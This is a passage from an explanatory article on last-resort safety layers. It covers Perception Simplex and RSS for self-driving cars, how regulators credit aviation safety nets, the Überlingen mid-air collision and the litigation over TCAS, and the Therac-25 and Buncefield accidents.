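- Information that depends on the detector's output would create a loop, which the proofs don't cover, so the design leaves it out.
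- It may use functions with no path to or from the detector. In the test system, lane detection is one.

The theorem for this last case is that a fault in the obstacle detector alone can't cause a failure if lane detection is correct. The car keeps the braking guarantee of Perception Simplex but no longer brakes hard for everything in the next lane.

The new design can be riskier than Perception Simplex when both functions are wrong at once. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault causes a failure by itself, $f_2$ the chance that an unchecked obstacle fault does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. With both faults present, the probability of failure is $f_1$ for Perception Simplex, $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ for the new design and $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ with no safety layer. If we invent figures of 0.2 for $f_1$ and 0.5 for the other two, these probabilities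 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal and point out that neither design guarantees anything in this situation. But the formulas don't imply that the extra risk is marginal, and with these figures the new design is twice as likely to fail as Perception Simplex.

It therefore matters how often both functions are wrong at once, which can't be determined from the paper's definition of independence. The paper counts two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera and laser. In the experiments, a single learned driving model, TransFuser++, produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections. A strange scene could easily cause errors in both, for the same reason that Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on the same inputs.

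The experiments are more a demonstration than a measurement. In a driving simulator, the group made the learned system miss a parked obstacle and ran each set-up ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed every time without a safety layer, and both designs with a safety layer stopped every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, nobody crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten, compared with seven for the version that could use lane information. The group tested the other link in a different simulator, where the car replanned and finished in 29 of 39 runs. The group never ran the two links together in one system.

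All of this assumes stationary obstacles, faultless sensors, working brakes and, in the tests, correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, so it suits motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. They treat crossing traffic, which is the main concern for a delivery robot on a pavement, as an open problem.

### A safeguard that also assigns blame

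On a public road, no safety boundary can protect a car against everything that other people might do. A car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if the car beside it suddenly swerves into it. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a boundary that takes this into account, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to guarantee only that a car which follows its rules will never cause an accident. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no accidents.

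The RSS rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. They also require a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Like Simplex, RSS works as a checker. The planner can propose any action, but once the situation becomes dangerous under the rules, the car must make a "proper response", which usually means braking. The same rules can be applied to the record after a crash to determine who failed to respond properly and is therefore to blame.

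The formula for following distance comes from imagining the worst reasonable case. The car in front, at speed $v_f$, brakes as hard as a car can, at $b_{max}$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, keeps accelerating at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee, $b_{min}$. The two won't touch if the gap at the start is at least

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

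or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, guaranteed braking of 4 and maximum braking of 8. The minimum gap is then $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ metres. The two-second rule that many drivers learn gives a gap of 40 metres.

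This example also illustrates the most common objection, that the formula is only as reliable as the numbers put into it. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 instead of 4, the gap shrinks to about 36 metres. Cautious values leave long gaps that other drivers fill, forcing the car to drop back. Less cautious values improve traffic flow but weaken the safety guarantee. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on the assumptions behind such models, lists the kinds of assumption that a developer has to make about other road users, but does not set their values. Choosing them is partly a decision about how much risk the public should accept.

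The safe distance also depends on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the effects of slopes, curves and poor grip. On a downhill slope of 10 per cent, both cars lose about 1 metre per second squared of braking, which increases the safe distance in the example from 56.5 metres to about 73. A car can't calculate its safe distance without values for its own grip and the slope.

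RSS also applies only after perception has finished. If the car doesn't detect the lorry ahead, the formula can't account for it. The Mobileye paper addresses this separately, by combining several sensing systems whose errors it assumes are approximately independent. Under that assumption, very low error rates look achievable with a manageable amount of testing, but experiments with separately written software did not find that kind of independence.

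A company can't settle legal fault by publishing a formula. A court may decide that a car that kept its calculated distance should still have slowed down because children were playing near the road. RSS can make the argument about fault more precise because everyone can see which assumption failed. This also makes it useful as a technical boundary, but I would trust it more to clarify the argument than to serve as that boundary, and others would too.

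### May a last resort count?

A builder who has a good final safeguard still has to decide how much the safety case may rely on it. People in aviation have argued about this for decades. The airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that answer radar signals. If two aircraft are getting too close, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, at most 35 seconds before the aircraft would be nearest to each other. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic in Europe, still calls the system a "last resort safety net". The two layers before it are the planning of airspace and traffic flows, and the controllers who keep aircraft apart.

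Under the European policy of the early 2000s, air traffic providers had to show that they met their safety target without help from safety nets, which include the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) and ground-based systems that warn controllers of a conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, likewise excludes collision avoidance systems from the calculated safety of separation in its *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005). ICAO's procedures also require controllers to treat aircraft with and without ACAS identically.

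In *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk Assessment is Wrong*, Brooker (2004) argued that the European policy was irrational and harmful. The safety target concerns deaths in collisions, and safety nets prevent some of those deaths, so a risk assessment that ignores the nets does not estimate the risk the target covers. Brooker also argued that the policy would slow improvements, and wanted risk assessments to include the nets' full effect.

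Suppose that 10 conflicts a year get past a region's controllers, the maximum permitted, and the safety nets resolve four out of five, leaving two. A new system would let 11 conflicts past the controllers but improve the nets so that they resolved 19 out of 20, leaving 0.55 a year. The provider couldn't introduce it because 11 exceeds the limit, even though the remaining risk would fall by almost three quarters.

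EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) followed the old policy, but an odd detail in it supports Brooker. Its model has a final barrier called "providence", the chance that two aircraft on conflicting paths miss each other. The overall safety target implicitly includes providence but excludes ACAS, so luck could help providers meet the target but the equipment could not.

The reply is that providers would use the credit to relax earlier layers of protection. In the same example, a provider allowed to count the improved nets could let 40 conflicts a year past the controllers and still report only two unresolved. If the nets then turned out to resolve only four out of five, eight would remain. The delivery robot's planner relied on its stop unit in the same way. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) warns that pressure for more capacity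 may lead providers to misuse safety nets, and that controllers who feel better protected may become less careful without noticing.

The evidence for the nets' performance was also weaker than it should be for a figure that other decisions depend on. The 2011 safety case estimates that ACAS reduces collision risk by about a factor of five. This estimate comes mainly from modelling, because mid-air collisions are too rare for operating experience to confirm it. The benefit also depends heavily on traffic density and how aircraft typically encounter each other, so a provider that changed its airspace could change the factor it was relying on. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Nets* (2017) gives a factor of up to ten for safety nets in general, if providers implement and operate them properly.

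ACAS is not fully independent of the layers before it either. Controllers' radar and ACAS both need the aircraft's transponder, and controllers and ACAS both rely on the pilots to carry out their instructions. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, pilots received conflicting instructions from the two. ACAS also has gaps by design. It gives no instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is close to the ground, and it is silenced while a stall or ground warning is active, since those dangers are more urgent.

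I think Brooker makes the stronger argument about how to calculate the total risk, while the policy's defenders are stronger on incentives.

The two are compatible if a provider has to report the risk both with and without the safety nets, because anyone can then see whether the risk with them fell while the risk without them rose.

The 2010 policy for ground-based safety nets, which replaced the one Brooker had criticised, moved in this direction. It allows a provider to count a safety net as part of a combination of measures against a hazard, but never as the only one. To do so, the provider has to explain what happens if the net fails and show that it isn't relying on the net unduly. EUROCONTROL still expects early safety arguments to show that separation stays tolerably safe both with and without the nets.

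That policy never covered ACAS, and newer European Union rules have replaced the regulations it was written to support. The principle has lasted, however. The 2017 guide describes safety nets as an additional margin on top of a service that is already safe, and the 2025 guide still treats ACAS as the last of three layers.

### How other industries count

Other industries have settled the same question differently.

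| Field | May the safety case count the later layer? | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, early 2000s | No | Separation must meet the target by itself |
| Air traffic, ground-based nets from 2010 | Yes, in combination | Never the only measure against a hazard |
| Chemical plants | Yes, as a number | The layer must be independent and open to audit |
| Nuclear plants | Yes, but it can't excuse a weak earlier level | Each level must be effective separately |
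| Cars | Yes, including the driver's reaction | Less credit if fewer drivers could cope |

The difference greatly affects how reliable the builder must make the first layer. Leaving the supervisor aside, suppose the delivery robot may have at most 0.02 collisions a year. If the builder may count the stop unit as failing on 1 demand in 100, as a chemical company would, the planner can misjudge two people a year. Under the old aviation rule, it could misjudge only one person in fifty years, even with the same stop unit.

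Under IEC 61511, the chemical industry's standard for safety systems, a company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system unless it builds that system to safety standards. A cap like this is a sensible compromise for a layer that probably works well but that nobody has verified, because the builder gets some credit for the layer and an optimistic estimate can do only limited damage.

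Car makers can count the driver's reaction as a safeguard. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, requires them to rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. For the most severe harm in the most common situations, a function needs the strictest integrity level, D, if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could keep control. If at least 90 per cent could, level C is enough, and if at least 99 per cent could, level B is enough. The driver's expected reaction therefore reduces the effort that the maker must put into the electronics. A delivery robot has no driver, so its builder could count only the reactions of pedestrians, and their ability to jump aside is not a safety feature of the robot.

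The nuclear rule is the strictest about keeping layers strong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes five levels of defence, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency measures outside the plant. Its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) make the "independent effectiveness" of the levels a necessary part of defence in depth. Nuclear engineers also multiply probabilities across levels to estimate the total risk, but a weak level isn't acceptable just because the total is low. Under the agency's design requirements, every level must also remain available at all times, and any exception must be justified for a particular mode of operation.

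According to the 2011 safety case, an airliner in Europe could generally fly for up to ten days with its ACAS out of order, or three days in German airspace. That allowance is consistent with a safety case in which ACAS gets no credit. A delivery company that counts its stop unit in its collision estimate can't apply the same reasoning. If the unit fails halfway through a round, the estimate no longer holds, and the robot should stop there and wait for someone to collect it.

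## What went wrong when a collision-avoidance system was described as a backup?

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided at about 35,000 feet above Überlingen, Germany. All 71 people on board died, and most of the passengers were children and young adults. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, and the systems' instructions would have kept them apart. One crew followed its system's instruction, but the other followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite of what theirs instructed.

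The problem at Überlingen was the stated role of TCAS, the American equipment behind the international ACAS standard. The makers' guide for pilots called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The word fairly describes when TCAS acts, but it is a poor guide to whom a pilot should obey. The families of 30 victims sued the makers, and the case ended with a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015).

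### A safeguard that needs two crews

TCAS measures the distance $R$ to another aircraft and how fast that distance is shrinking, and works out roughly how many seconds remain:

$$\tau = \frac{R}{-dR/dt}$$

*Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* (Ladkin, 2004) gives the typical warning times above 20,000 feet. About 48 seconds before closest approach, the pilots get a traffic alert and should look out for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Each crew should then do so at 1,500 feet per minute without asking the controller first. If the gap isn't opening fast enough, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse both instructions.

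TCAS therefore depends on both crews obeying it. If one obeys and the other does the opposite, they can end up worse off than if both had ignored it.

### The other layers that night

The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this part of German airspace from Zurich. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, one controller was handling all of it alone while his colleague rested, as was usual on quiet nights. When a late Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, the controller had to keep moving to a second radar screen ten feet away.

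Technicians' work on the main control system had also disabled the visual warning that shows controllers two aircraft on converging paths. The telephone system was out of service, and someone had programmed the backup line incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his screen and tried three times to ring Zurich. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom he couldn't reach.

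EUROCONTROL commissioned Johnson (2004) to review the official investigation. His *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* adds that paper strips had replaced part of the flight-plan system during the maintenance work, and that they didn't show the conflict. The maintenance was therefore a common-cause failure in the sense used earlier, since one planned job weakened several of the controller's aids together. Johnson criticises the investigators for saying little about the risk assessment that should come before such work. He also notes that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to this accident.

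The FAA's timeline, converted here into seconds before the collision, shows how the last layer failed.

| Seconds left | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The pilot in charge of the Russian aircraft, a Tupolev, orders the descent |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo crew, in a Boeing, to descend. The Boeing descends, and so does the Tupolev |
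| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller warns the Tupolev's crew of traffic to their right. The Boeing is to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

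The Tupolev's crew noticed that the TCAS command contradicted the controller's instruction. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb", and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the command again five seconds before the collision.

The controller's first instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, which Ladkin puts at seven nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The aircraft were closing at about 700 knots, so they came within seven nautical miles of each other 36 seconds before the collision. The instruction came only about seven seconds before that point, and no airliner could comfortably descend 1,000 feet in that time, as the Tupolev needed to do.

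Still, the instruction would probably have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no advisories. Ladkin gives a short proof. The Boeing had clearance to fly level, and its captain left that level only because of a TCAS advisory. If he had stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed about 600 feet below, by Ladkin's figure. (The FAA's collision altitude implies about 1,100 feet.) So the use of TCAS was a necessary cause of this collision, even if the equipment worked as its designers intended.

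That failure differs from the shared-cause failures in the earlier sections. TCAS kept working when the controller's aids did not, so it was independent in that respect. But independent layers can also give contradictory orders, and the controller had no automatic way of knowing that TCAS had given any. He could learn of the Boeing's descent only from its crew's radio call, which he missed.

### The reversal that never came

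For 36 seconds the two aircraft descended at nearly the same height. TCAS could have reversed its instructions, sending the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down, but it didn't. Its designers had included reversals in version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, because experience had shown that in some encounters one pilot doesn't follow the instructions.

A reversal required, among other conditions, a height difference of at least 100 feet between the aircraft. Germany's accident investigation office, the BFU, concluded that the criteria had not been met and that TCAS had worked as designed. Ladkin thinks this means the fault lies in the design. He can't imagine a clearer sign of a continuing collision course than two aircraft closing at 700 knots and matching each other's height throughout their descent.

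The families' lawyers argued instead that the height difference had exceeded 100 feet and that the units had failed to detect this because they processed altitude data too slowly. They pointed out that the recordings repeatedly showed the same altitude for four seconds, although TCAS should update it every second. The makers replied that the recorder stored height only in steps of 128 feet. At 1,200 feet per minute, an aircraft takes about six seconds to descend one step, so the recorded altitude could stay the same for four seconds even if TCAS was updating every second. The Tribunal Supremo noted, however, that the aircraft sometimes descended much faster. At 2,500 feet per minute, for example, one step takes only about three seconds.

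The trial judge thought a difference of more than 100 feet possible or even probable, but not certain enough to count as proved. The appeal court considered it proved and found a manufacturing defect. The Tribunal Supremo had to decide only whether the appeal court's reading of the evidence was obviously wrong or arbitrary, and it decided that it was not. It also observed that the American laws governing the case required only that a fact be more probable than not, which seems to be a lower standard than the trial judge had applied.

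The manufacturing defect is the least secure finding in the case. The investigators thought the equipment had worked as designed, the two lower courts disagreed about whether it was defective, and the highest court didn't reweigh the evidence.

### What "backup" meant, and to whom

The BFU criticised the pilot guide for TCAS 2000 for calling the system "a backup to the ATC (Air Traffic Control) system". The investigators thought a pilot could take this to mean that the controller's instructions always came first. A later part used "backup" again but then told pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicted the controller. The investigators wanted the guide to state plainly that TCAS was a last line of defence and that pilots must obey it.

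Other documents were worse, including the Tupolev's own operating manual, which described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. Ladkin lists conflicting rules and advice that applied to the flight. EUROCONTROL told pilots always to follow a resolution advisory, the German rules allowed an exception for a pilot who could see the other aircraft, and ICAO's rules left the final choice to the captain. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on an FAA circular that the BFU considered clear.

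The makers did not invent the term "backup", which the FAA traces through the system's history. In 1967 the American airlines' association specified that an airborne system must not substitute for air traffic control, and that air traffic control should not be designed to rely on it. In a 1978 document, the FAA called a forerunner of TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and ICAO used the same term for ACAS in a 1985 circular.

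Those documents were mostly written for people planning an air traffic system, and for them "backup" is a sensible warning against relying on TCAS, much like the later policy of leaving it out of safety calculations. But a pilot with half a minute left needs to know whose instruction to follow. TCAS was last in time, and it could only work if it also had final authority. The word "backup" conveys that TCAS comes last but, if anything, suggests that it lacks final authority.

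At a Congressional hearing in 1992, a pilots' union representative called TCAS an emergency back-up and a system of last resort, but also said that pilots should respond to its warnings "in a mandatory sense". The word "back-up" did less damage than the lack of an accompanying clear rule on how to respond to the warnings.

The rule may have stayed vague partly because early guidance expected a typical TCAS manoeuvre to take an aircraft only 300 to 500 feet off its level. Controllers would hardly notice that, so there seemed little need to settle whether their instructions or those from TCAS took priority. A near-collision in January 2001 gave clear warning that this was wrong. A controller in Tokyo mixed up two Japan Air Lines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's crew then received a TCAS instruction to climb but kept descending, while the other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending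 on its own TCAS instruction. The crews could see each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan sent its recommendations to ICAO, which stressed that pilots must always comply with TCAS, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

### Three courts, three answers

After the accident, the families sued the airline in Spain and pursued Skyguide in Switzerland. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) reports that in 2007 a Swiss criminal court gave three Skyguide managers suspended prison sentences and a fourth employee a suspended fine, and acquitted four others. A relative of some of the victims had killed the controller in February 2004.

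The families also sued Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), the two American makers of TCAS 2000. They first sued in the United States, but a federal judge in New Jersey accepted the companies' argument that the case had little connection with the state and sent the families to the Spanish courts, where they filed in Barcelona in 2007. Under an international convention on product liability, the Spanish courts applied the law of each company's home state, New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

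The convention applies the law of the victim's own country if the victim acquired the product there, and the companies argued that the passengers had done so by buying their tickets in Russia. The Tribunal Supremo answered that buying a ticket does not give a passenger anything like an owner's control over the aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

| Court | Defects found | Fault | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
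| Trial court, March 2010 | Information | Air traffic control 60%, pilot 20%, makers 20% | about $10.5 million |
| Appeal court, May 2012 | Design, manufacturing, information | Makers 100% | about $66 million |
| Tribunal Supremo, January 2015 | Manufacturing, information | Air traffic control 50%, makers 50% | Honeywell's unchanged, ACSS's halved |

The trial judge assigned 60 per cent of the responsibility to air traffic control and 40 per cent to the pilot's error, then divided the 40 per cent equally between the pilot and the guide that had helped to mislead him.

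The appeal court, by contrast, held the makers wholly responsible. It accepted that air traffic control had worked badly, but reasoned that TCAS existed for such occasions. Because a reversal would have prevented the collision, the court called the failure to issue one the "final cause". It also raised the damages sharply, to $3 million for a typical death.

### The last barrier

Before the Tribunal Supremo, the companies argued that the danger came from flying and from the mistakes of pilots and controllers, not from TCAS. They said that a safeguard that fails to remove a danger it did not create is at worst useless, which is a matter between the seller and the buyer. On that view, the airline might have had a complaint, but the passengers' families would not.

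The court rejected this, pointing to airbags, seat belts and fire-protection systems, which also exist to limit dangers that come from elsewhere. If a defect stops such a product from doing its job, the maker is liable to the people the product should have protected. The court called TCAS a product of "última barrera" (last barrier) and thought this reasoning applied even more strongly when the potential harm was catastrophic.

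It is hard to see how product liability could cover safety components on any other view, since nearly all of them deal with dangers they didn't create. The companies' argument was also weak on the facts. The court mentioned that TCAS could increase the risk of an accident in some situations. In his proof, Ladkin explains that TCAS did so here by moving the Boeing off a level where it would have been safe.

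The companies fared better on the design claim. The FAA's technical standard prescribed the software's algorithms, and the makers could not sell a unit that departed from them. A proposal to improve the reversal logic, called CP112, had existed since 2000, and the appeal court had treated its absence from the units as a design defect. But no maker could install it until the authorities approved a version of it. The Tribunal Supremo added that such strictness has a practical reason, because TCAS units from different manufacturers have to coordinate with each other in flight, so one company can't improve its own logic alone.

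The makers succeeded in their defence because they had complied with mandatory rules that left them no choice on this point. The court did not hold that meeting a minimum standard always protects a manufacturer. Nor did it accept that the product represented the best available technology, because the appeal court had found that the improvement already existed. *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, raises the concern that this can leave a gap, because those who set standards and certify products are responsible for the design choices but victims can't hold them liable.

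The makers wrote the pilot guide themselves. Under the American definition the court used, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The makers argued that the guide was clear enough for its professional readers. The court replied that a guide must also deal with foreseeable mistakes by other people, such as a controller contradicting TCAS. The guide had to be especially clear because TCAS had only recently become mandatory in European airspace, and some pilots came from countries, such as Russia, that didn't require it.

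### Why the last barrier doesn't take all the blame

The appeal court had reasoned that if TCAS, the last barrier, should have saved the aircraft, earlier mistakes were legally irrelevant. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed. It accepted that the last failure in a chain is sometimes so serious that earlier ones should be disregarded in law, but here the earlier failures were grave as well. Air traffic control is itself a safety system that pilots trust, and Skyguide had too few staff on duty and faulty communications. Its controller neither noticed the conflict in time nor checked whether his instruction had solved it.

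The court held Skyguide and the makers equally responsible because both should have prevented the collision, both failed, and either could have prevented it by working properly. The last reason doesn't distinguish a slight failure from a grave one, since in any accident that gets through several layers, each layer could have stopped it. The court said the two failures were of similar gravity, but it gave no detailed comparison, and the trial judge had split responsibility for the same events three to one against air traffic control.

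The appeal court assigned the pilots no share of the liability. It adopted the reasoning of the Swiss criminal judgments that the controller's confident instructions had given the crew good reason to trust him, and the Tribunal Supremo let that stand.

The law of a manufacturer's home state determined whether Skyguide's half reduced what that manufacturer owed. Under New Jersey law, as Honeywell's own expert described it, a court can divide fault only among the parties to the case. Skyguide was not a defendant in Barcelona, so Honeywell got no reduction.

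Arizona has several liability, so each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages. A court there may assign fault to an absent party if the defendant gives notice before trial, and the Tribunal Supremo decided that ACSS had given notice by blaming Skyguide and the crew in its written defence. The families replied that a maker whose product must protect people even when others are negligent can't share the blame with those others. The experts disagreed about whether Arizona law accepted this exception. Spanish courts require foreign law to be proved as a fact, and nobody had proved the exception, so the general rule applied. The judgment is therefore weak authority on how Arizona's own courts would treat a failed safeguard.

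For a typical death, the appeal court had set damages of $3 million, half from each company. Afterwards, Honeywell still owed $1.5 million, but ACSS owed $750,000. The other $750,000 corresponded to Skyguide's share of ACSS's half, and the families would have to seek it elsewhere. Many families had already settled with Honeywell out of court, so only the ACSS figure mattered to them. The total awards in the judgment fell from about $66 million to about $42 million. The court indicated that if Spanish law had governed the case, the European product liability rules would have decided the question of shared fault. Those rules do not reduce a maker's liability because a third party contributed to the damage.

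### Would clearer wording have saved the aircraft?

The companies complained that nobody had explained how different words in a guide would have prevented the collision. The Tribunal Supremo answered from common experience that proper warnings about a danger prevent the harm that goes with it, and that otherwise the law would have no reason to require them. That is a persuasive reason for having a duty to warn, but it provides no evidence about this particular crew.

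Such evidence has to show that the guide's wording affected what pilots did. The link between the guide and pilots' training is fairly strong. According to the FAA, one of the two airlines had based its TCAS training on the makers' guide and taught its crews to give the controller priority. The trial judge found that the guide had also shaped the procedures in the flight manuals. If the guide had plainly told pilots to obey TCAS over the controller, training would probably have included that instruction, though regulators were also giving contradictory advice.

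The causal argument also depends on what the crew would have done with better training. The Boeing's crew had clear instructions and obeyed at once, but they are a poor comparison because no controller was telling them to climb. The Tupolev's pilots had begun to act on the controller's order to descend two seconds before TCAS contradicted it. To obey TCAS, they would have had to abandon a manoeuvre they had just started and disregard a controller who seemed to have a full view of the traffic. The Japanese crew of 2001 also kept descending.

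Nineteen seconds before the collision, the controller made things harder by reporting the traffic on the wrong side. Ladkin reports that the Tupolev's commander then believed there was a third aircraft, which TCAS wasn't displaying. That belief may explain why the crew didn't change their minds, but it can't explain their first decision, because the TCAS climb instruction had already been active for 17 seconds.

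The courts excused the pilots partly because the controller had been so convincing and partly because the guide was unclear. These reasons are in tension, because the guide explains less of what the crew did if the controller's voice explains more of it.

The guide probably contributed to the accident. The copilot's objection shows that the crew had the right information and that at least one of them took it seriously. A rule they had practised could have settled the argument in his favour. Changing the sentence in the guide without changing the training or the Tupolev manual would probably have made little difference. The trial judge's finding of 20 per cent fault seems to fit this evidence better than the appeal court's 100 per cent, although a percentage of fault is not the probability that the accident would have been avoided.

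### How the rules and the software changed

EUROCONTROL sent out a bulletin that same month titled "Follow the RA!" (RA is short for resolution advisory). In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO give TCAS priority over controllers. From November 2003, ICAO strengthened its procedures to stress that pilots should follow an advisory and never manoeuvre against it, and set requirements for what airlines' manuals and training must cover. The BFU also asked for a rewrite of the TCAS 2000 guide and for a link that would show controllers when TCAS has given an instruction.

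Ladkin objected to making obedience to TCAS compulsory. Until then the captain had always had the final decision about the safety of the aircraft, and researchers had proved the TCAS algorithms correct only for encounters between two aircraft. He sketched a case with three in which he couldn't tell whether the logic would resolve the conflict. Two aircraft approach each other while a third descends towards them, and the instructions that separate one pair may send another pair down together. The objection matters in rare cases, but Überlingen was the more common kind, in which two crews need to know in advance what the other will do, and they can't know that if each captain is free to decide.

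The software took much longer to change. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, allows reversals in more of the situations where two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, and no longer requires the 100-foot difference. It also replaced an instruction to adjust vertical speed, which pilots had sometimes carried out in the wrong direction, with the simpler "level off". Both changes allow for pilots who still respond incorrectly under the stricter rules. Makers could sell the new version from April 2009, almost seven years after the collision.

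## What has happened when a single safety layer was relied on too heavily?

TCAS was still working when the two aircraft collided over Überlingen. In the five cases below, by contrast, the layer people relied on most had already failed or had never been able to do what they assumed. Usually nobody found out until the layer was needed. Investigators examined four of the cases in depth. For the fifth, a database deletion in 2026, the main evidence comes from the customer and its hosting company, who disagree on some points.

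### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a machine that treated tumours with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) by Clark Turner and Nancy Leveson.

The machine could aim a beam of electrons at the patient or use the beam to make X-rays. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current, because a metal target and a filter absorbed most of the energy before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the machine would use the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position.

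An older model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks, reusing some code from earlier machines. The Therac-25 still nominally had other layers, including a dose monitor, error messages, and an operator who could see and hear the patient by camera and intercom.

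In March 1986, several safeguards failed to protect a patient being treated with a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed X for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to E for electrons within the eight seconds that the machine took to set its magnets. The software missed the correction. The overdose was so large that it saturated the dose monitor, which then displayed a dose that was too low. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient because the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

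The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. A physicist in Chicago noticed that the older machine blew fuses when students entered treatments erratically, because its hardware was cutting off the beam. The hardware interlocks were therefore partly responsible for the code's good record on the Therac-20, and AECL seems to have trusted the code because of that record.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine left out programming errors but put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the company couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch on the turntable, changed the design and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

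The victims' lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court divided the blame between AECL and the hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective, and AECL eventually added hardware that could shut off the beam without the software.

### Buncefield: a switch that depended on a padlock

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had a much simpler device as its last protection against overfilling a tank. *Buncefield*, published by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority) after the criminal trial, explains what went wrong with it.

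On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline that the control room could not shut off directly. The tank had a gauge with three alarms and a separate high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline's valves. A retaining wall and the site's drains were meant to contain any spill. The gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, and because all three alarms relied on its readings, none could sound. Petrol began spilling from the roof at 05:37, and the vapour exploded at 06:01, after more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The blast injured over 40 people but killed nobody, because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet.

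The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice that the level on the display had stopped rising. But they had a single screen for all the tanks, Tank 912's window was at or near the back of the stack, and they were used to waiting for the alarms.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle. Sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody found the cause.

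That left the high-level switch, designed and made by TAV Engineering and supplied for the tank by Motherwell in 2004. It had a test lever that, when lifted, simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. Lowering the lever was a way to test switches that guard against a tank running low, but on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever level between tests. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they left it off, so after a test the lever could stay down or drop under its own weight.

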